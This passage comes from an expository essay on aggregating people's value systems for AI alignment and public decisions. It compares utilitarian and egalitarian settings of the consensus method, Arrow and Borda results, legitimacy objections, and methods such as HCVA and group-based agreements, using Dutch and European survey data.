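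Merging interpretations and preferences separately can overturn a unanimous decision. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on freedom, and scores a proposal at 0.5 for safety and −1 for freedom. Ben has the opposite weights, and scores it at −1 for safety and 0.5 for freedom. The weighted total is 0.2 for each of them, so both favour the proposal. Averaging their weights and scores separately gives each value a weight of 0.5 and a score of −0.25. The consensus total is then −0.25, so the proposal is rejected even though both of them support it.

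Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest a remedy they call minimal decision divergence, which means choosing the consensus whose decisions differ least from those people would make using their own value systems. They haven't yet published an algorithm for it. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues present their limits on how far each person will move as a way to minimize this divergence, but two value systems with similar numbers can still lead to different decisions.

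Other researchers have applied impossibility theorems like Arrow's to AI in general. In 2018 Peter Eckersley used impossibility theorems from population ethics to argue that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people shouldn't have a single exact objective function. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra used Arrow's theorem to argue that no voting rule could align a model trained on human feedback with everyone, and recommended aligning models with narrower groups.

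Training on human feedback is similar to the consensus method at p = 2. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the standard way to fit a reward model, which scores responses during training, ranks them by their Borda scores. This is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. Adding near-duplicates of a response can then change the scores of the others. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) holds that a final ranking of responses should respect unanimous and majority preferences.

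*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) concerns strategyproof rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. One of its main examples is random dictatorship, where a person chosen at random decides. The consensus method is not strategyproof at p = 2. In the five-person example, the person who put the value in position 3 could report position 5 instead, which would move the mean from 2.4 to 2.8, closer to the 3 they want. The median would stay at 2 despite the false report.

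### Replies to the theorem, and what they cost

Independence may be too strong a requirement. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, objects that it prevents a rule from taking account of how strongly people prefer one option to another, and he proposes a weaker condition. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, explains that this condition lets the group's comparison of A and B depend on both the order in which each voter ranks them and how many other options the voter ranks between them. In the worked example, two people moved C out from between B and A, so Maskin's condition permits the reversal.

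The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition together with several widely accepted axioms. Maskin's proof assumed a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that small changes in preferences shouldn't matter too much. These results are a good argument for p = 2 over the other settings when people give strict rankings, because the other settings must violate at least one of the axioms.

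The number of values ranked between A and B now stands for strength of preference, which is a drawback because that number depends on which values are on the list. Maskin points out that his condition still prevents vote-splitting, in which a similar option draws support away from another. But the opposite effect occurs in the first set of rankings in the worked example, where everyone places C directly below B, as they would a near-duplicate of B, and this helps B. Without C, A would win by 1.4 to 1.6. An analyst who split one value into two, as Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest for security, could raise that value in the ranking in the same way.

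Another reply is to collect more than rankings. Arrow's theorem assumes that only the order of the items counts, so it doesn't apply to a rule that averages people's graded scores for each value. But such a rule needs one person's scores to be comparable with another's, and the Dutch points aren't. Grading comparisons between pairs of values isn't enough, because the average grades can still form a cycle.

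Abia Alonso and colleagues question the importance of the classical axioms. They think anyone merging value systems should give priority to ethical properties and the needs of the application. A municipality might well care more about not ignoring a minority than about independence of irrelevant alternatives. But ethical properties need equally careful checking, as the egalitarian label shows. Independence also matters ethically, because without it, whoever draws up the list of values can change the order of the existing ones by adding another.

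## Choosing the ethical principle, and who has the right to choose it

In the European case, which value comes first depends on the analyst's settings. Lera-Leri and colleagues merged the value systems of 34 countries twice, once weighting the countries equally and once weighting them by population. The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity over permissiveness, where a number above 0.5 means religiosity comes first.

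| p | Equal influence | Influence by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When countries have equal influence, religiosity leads at every p, though barely at p = 1. With population weights, permissiveness leads at p = 1 and p = 2, because large countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain prefer it, and religiosity overtakes it between p = 2 and p = 3. The consensus interpretations also change with p. With population weights and the same survey answers, same-sex parenthood scores 0.187 for permissiveness at p = 1 and −0.077 at p = infinity, so it goes from promoting the value to demoting it.

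Both columns end at 0.580 because only the largest gap counts at p = infinity. The consensus then lies midway between the two extremes, 0.94 for Georgia and 0.22 for Czechia. The other 32 countries could take any positions between those two without affecting it, and population no longer matters. But Czechia alone could reverse the order, since the midpoint would be 0.47 if its entry were 0.

Whether population affects the consensus at p = infinity, the egalitarian setting, depends on whether the formula raises each country's weight to the power p. Lera-Leri and colleagues raise only the gap to the power p and then multiply it by the weight, so the weight's effect fades as p grows. In their 2023 paper on combining ethical principles, Salas-Molina and colleagues raise the weight to the power p as well, which preserves its effect. Suppose a group with a weight of 3 puts an entry at 0, and a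 group with a weight of 1 puts it at 1. The first formula gives a consensus of 0.25 at p = 2 and 0.5 at p = infinity, while the second gives 0.1 and 0.25. An analyst who wants larger groups to count for more in the egalitarian setting needs the second formula.

### Guidance on choosing p

Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the consensus at each p is from the results at p = 1 and p = infinity. The two distances are equal at the transition point, which is about 3 in the Dutch case and between 2 and 3 in the European one. Values of p below it lean utilitarian, and values above it lean egalitarian. The result becomes practically the same as at infinity when p reaches 13 for the Dutch rankings, 15 for the Dutch interpretations, 6 for the European preferences and 7 for the European interpretations.

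The method merges preferences and interpretations separately, so the same p can give a mostly utilitarian result for one and a mostly egalitarian result for the other. The decision-maker should check for this, then look at the residuals to see how much the average gap grows as the largest gap shrinks.

This advice explains what a setting does but not which one is right. It also implies that a council couldn't adopt p = 3 as a standing rule and expect the same kind of compromise every time, because the transition point moves with the data. Salas-Molina and colleagues concede that values of p other than 1, 2 and infinity are hard to interpret.

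Abia Alonso and colleagues try to match p to the situation. They suggest p = 1 for a citywide budget vote with high and representative participation, p = infinity for decisions that matter a great deal to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps, and an intermediate value where poorer residents are less likely to take part.

The last two suggestions are doubtful. A high p gives more influence to people with unusual value systems, who may not be the people a decision affects most. A wheelchair user, for example, may have ordinary values. Poorer residents with views near the middle would gain nothing from a higher p, and those who don't take part aren't counted. Giving more weight to the poorer residents who do take part would be a more direct correction.

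### The legitimacy objection

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single aggregate view for an AI system to discover, so the system's designers must decide on standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out those views) and aggregation (how to combine them). They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because any process for making them first needs rules about who takes part. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

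Baum was criticising earlier proposals for AI systems that would learn their ethics from people. The consensus method didn't exist yet, but his argument also applies to it. Measurement and aggregation correspond to two of the steps of value inference, but standing has no step of its own, and someone has settled it before the analysis begins.

The Dutch consensus covers only 795 of the 1,376 people who took part in the consultation. It also leaves out future residents, who will also live with the energy policy. Baum warns that an AI system is likely to give future generations little consideration unless its designers give them standing from the start.

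The European case raises a different problem of standing, because its members are countries. The preferences of the 6% of Georgians who don't find religion important aren't counted separately. The egalitarian setting, which is supposed to protect minorities, gives extra influence to Georgia and therefore to its 94% majority.

A similar objection applies to the choice of p and the weights. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, call aggregation "a normative decision in its own right". They argue that combining people's moral views still relies on moral theory, but moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see. The consensus method at least makes p and the weights visible, but people who can see these choices haven't necessarily authorised them.

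People may also try to influence the result. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of later work by Seth Baum, recommends responding with a mix of ethics and governance. Ethics is needed because some attempts to change society's values are good. The consensus method has no ethical or governance safeguards against manipulation.

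The hardest part of the objection is why anyone should be bound by a consensus they never accepted. The Dutch participants never agreed to a ranking of values or to a rule for producing one. Baum and Slavkovik mention an alternative from Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who would derive principles for AI from a fair process of deliberation. People's acceptance would then depend on their part in the process, not on how far the result is from their own values. Baum and Slavkovik think this still leaves open who takes part and how the process combines their judgements.

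Lera-Leri and colleagues present their method as a source of information for a decision-maker, who must weigh a larger average gap against a smaller distance to the minority. This answer is reasonable for a municipality, because an elected council can look at the results for several values of p, can reject all of them, and is accountable to voters for its decision. It is much weaker for an AI system that acts directly on the consensus, since nobody would then weigh the trade-off in each case.

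Ordinary participation also has legitimacy problems. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that Paris's participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, attracted 137,622 voters in 2023, about 6.5% of residents. Low turnout tends to favour wealthier citizens. They cite work by Serramia and colleagues, who combined participants' votes with an estimate of society's values and found that the compromise satisfied both participants and non-participants well. A consensus value system used in this way could represent people who don't vote, but the estimate would have to come from a representative survey, not from another consultation that people choose to join.

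### Combining several principles

If people disagree about the right p, an analyst could use more than one. Salas-Molina and colleagues look for the consensus that minimises a weighted sum of distances:

`Σ_p λ_p × U_p`

Here p runs over the chosen principles, U_p is the distance function for principle p, and λ_p is its importance. For instance, if three groups each support a different principle, λ_p could reflect the size of the group that supports p.

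Simply adding the distances doesn't work, because they are on different scales. U_p is the sum of all the gaps at p = 1 but only the largest gap at p = infinity, and in the paper's test case its lowest achievable values are 184.17 and 4 respectively. If both are given equal importance, the p = 1 term is so much larger that the combined consensus is identical to the one for p = 1 alone.

Salas-Molina and colleagues therefore divide each U_p by the lowest value it can reach on its own. Each term then equals 1 at its principle's optimum and grows proportionally as the consensus moves away from it.

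The test data come from Lycksele in Sweden, where seven people who used a forest for recreation compared five planning criteria in pairs. The table describes the gaps between their judgements and the consensus.

| Principles used | Average gap | Variance of gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 |
| p = 2 | 1.20 | 1.45 | 4.57 |
| p = infinity | 3.03 | 1.75 | 4.00 |
| 1 and infinity, not reweighted | 1.05 | 2.47 | 6.00 |
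| 1 and infinity, reweighted | 1.13 | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| 1, 2 and infinity, reweighted | 1.15 | 1.70 | 4.00 |

Under the reweighted formula, the p = 1 consensus scores 1 for its own principle and 6/4 = 1.5 for the egalitarian one, a total of 2.5. The reweighted combination of the two gets about 1.08 and 1, a total of 2.08, which is lower and therefore better.

Adding p = 1 to the egalitarian formula leaves the largest gap unchanged but lowers the average gap from 3.03 to 1.13, by bringing the consensus closer to people on the gaps that the egalitarian formula leaves out. This is a good reason to use a combination even when a decision-maker has already settled on an egalitarian principle.

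Combining principles does less to make the choice legitimate, because someone still chooses which principles to include. In the version Salas-Molina and colleagues test, the reweighted formula also makes all principles contribute equally, however many people support each one. An analyst could multiply each principle's term by the number of people who support it, but would first have to ask people which principle they support.

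### Asking people which principle they prefer

Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, object that in all these methods a central authority picks the principle. They want to ask the people affected, because people's principles may not match their interests. In their example, Charlie wants a metro station near his house, but as a utilitarian he may approve a plan that puts stations in the most crowded districts instead.

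Their method, HCVA, first merges people's preferences between utilitarianism and egalitarianism into a single p. It then uses that p to merge their value systems by lp-regression.

They tested it on the 2016 European Social Survey, a different survey from the European Values Study. For each country, they used two values, traditionalism and hedonism, and one action to judge, an EU-wide social benefit scheme. They based the ethical principle on a question about whether a fair society needs small differences in standards of living, counting agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian. HCVA produced p = 2.5.

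Trevorrow and Ajmeri compared the result with four others: p = 1, p = 10 as a stand-in for infinity, the transition point of Lera-Leri and colleagues (2.2 here), and the combined method of Salas-Molina and colleagues. They counted each country as voting for the consensus closest to its own value system.

| Method | First-choice votes | Borda score | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCVA (p = 2.5) | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |
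| Transition point (p = 2.2) | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| p = 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| Combined principles | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| p = 10 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |

HCVA won both votes, but its median gap was larger than that of the transition point or the combined method. Trevorrow and Ajmeri also invented eight sets of preferences between the principles. The transition point, which ignores those preferences, won on seven. HCVA won only where the preferences strongly favoured people's own values.

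All five methods gave a preference for traditionalism over hedonism of between 0.35 and 0.37, and support for the benefit scheme of between −0.02 and 0. So it hardly mattered here who chose p, unlike in the population-weighted European case.

The survey question is also a poor guide to what people think about merging values. Someone can want small differences in income and still think that the majority's values should prevail. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that the question wasn't designed for this purpose. They also assume that people answer without considering their own position, because otherwise members of a minority could gain by calling themselves egalitarian.

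A deeper difficulty is that merging preferences about p also requires choosing a value of p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri merge them at p = 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result hardly changes, average the results, and choose the p whose result is closest to the average. They accept that this method isn't completely unbiased, since the stopping point affects which p is chosen.

Under the procedure as described, if every country swapped its support for the two principles, all the merged results would be mirror images of the old ones, and the same p would still be closest to the average. The choice of p would therefore depend on how opinions are spread, not on which principle people prefer. It would be simpler to show people the consensus at several values of p and ask which they could accept.

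### Several agreements, and a right to refuse

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues drop the requirement of a single consensus. In their method, presented at AAMAS in May 2026, each person's limit on how far they will move has two parts, one for interpretations and one for weights. The software links people whose value systems are close enough, then repeatedly moves each person's value system towards those of the people they are linked to, while also pulling it back towards the original. It adds and removes links as the distances change, and each connected group ends with one shared value system.

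The researchers tried four levels of tolerance on 876 participants in the Dutch consultation. They based the levels on how far apart the participants' value systems were.

| Tolerance | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| First quartile of distances | 45 |
| Median distance | 8 |
| Third quartile | 3 |
| Maximum distance | 1 |

The lowest tolerance produced one large group and many small ones, many of them containing a single person. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the version with eight groups, one of which ranks becoming a major energy supplier first among the six options while another ranks it last. In the European data, the median tolerance produced two groups. Mainly Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, formed a group that leaned towards religiosity, while the other group was mostly Western European and leaned towards permissiveness. These two agreements describe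 the continent better than a consensus of 0.580 does.

The reported gains in fit need some caution. Adding groups improves the fit almost by construction, and the only outside baselines were the consensus at p = 1 and at p = infinity. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measure utility by squared gaps, so the natural comparison would have been p = 2, which minimises squared gaps when everyone has equal influence.

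The right to refuse is also weaker than it sounds. The researchers set the limits, so no participant refused anything. The published rule compares linked people's current positions with one another, without checking the group's result against each person's original position. Suppose five people start at 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 on a scale, and each has a limit of 2. Everyone is within 2 of a neighbour, so the whole chain can settle at 3, which moves the people at each end by 3. A final check against everyone's original position would fix this, and anyone moved beyond their limit could then leave the group.

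Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a government could propose different policies for different parts of a municipality if the groups live in different places. This would suit local energy projects better than a shared power grid. They also suggest using the groups to target marketing or electoral campaigns. People who joined a consultation to influence energy policy could reasonably object to that. A right to refuse should cover how the results are used as well as their content.

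### Decisions and deliberation

Even a value system that everyone accepts may lead to decisions they don't accept, as Ana and Ben's averaged values did. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that in a participatory budget, each citizen's value system would lead to a different set of funded proposals. Before adopting a consensus value system, a council could compare those sets with the one the consensus would produce. Citizens would then have something more concrete to accept or reject than a table of weights.

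People could also work out shared values by talking to one another. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a municipality without the money for detailed surveys could ask a panel of citizens to draft a value system. Deliberation encourages voluntary compromise, while a formula may impose a result. Talking can also narrow differences over what a value means.

Deliberation has its own biases. Panel members may suppress their doubts to preserve harmony, or push one another towards more extreme views. A different panel might reach a different result, whereas a formula always gives the same output for the same data. Panels are also slow and hard to run on a large scale, and someone has to decide who sits on them, which again raises Seth Baum's question of standing.

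Some procedures combine the two approaches. Abia Alonso and colleagues cite the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and revise their judgements before someone aggregates them. Anonymity reduces social pressure. In Súdwest-Fryslân, a panel like the one that helped develop the policy options could have chosen the list of values and the setting of p before anyone saw the results, when its members couldn't tell which setting would favour their side.
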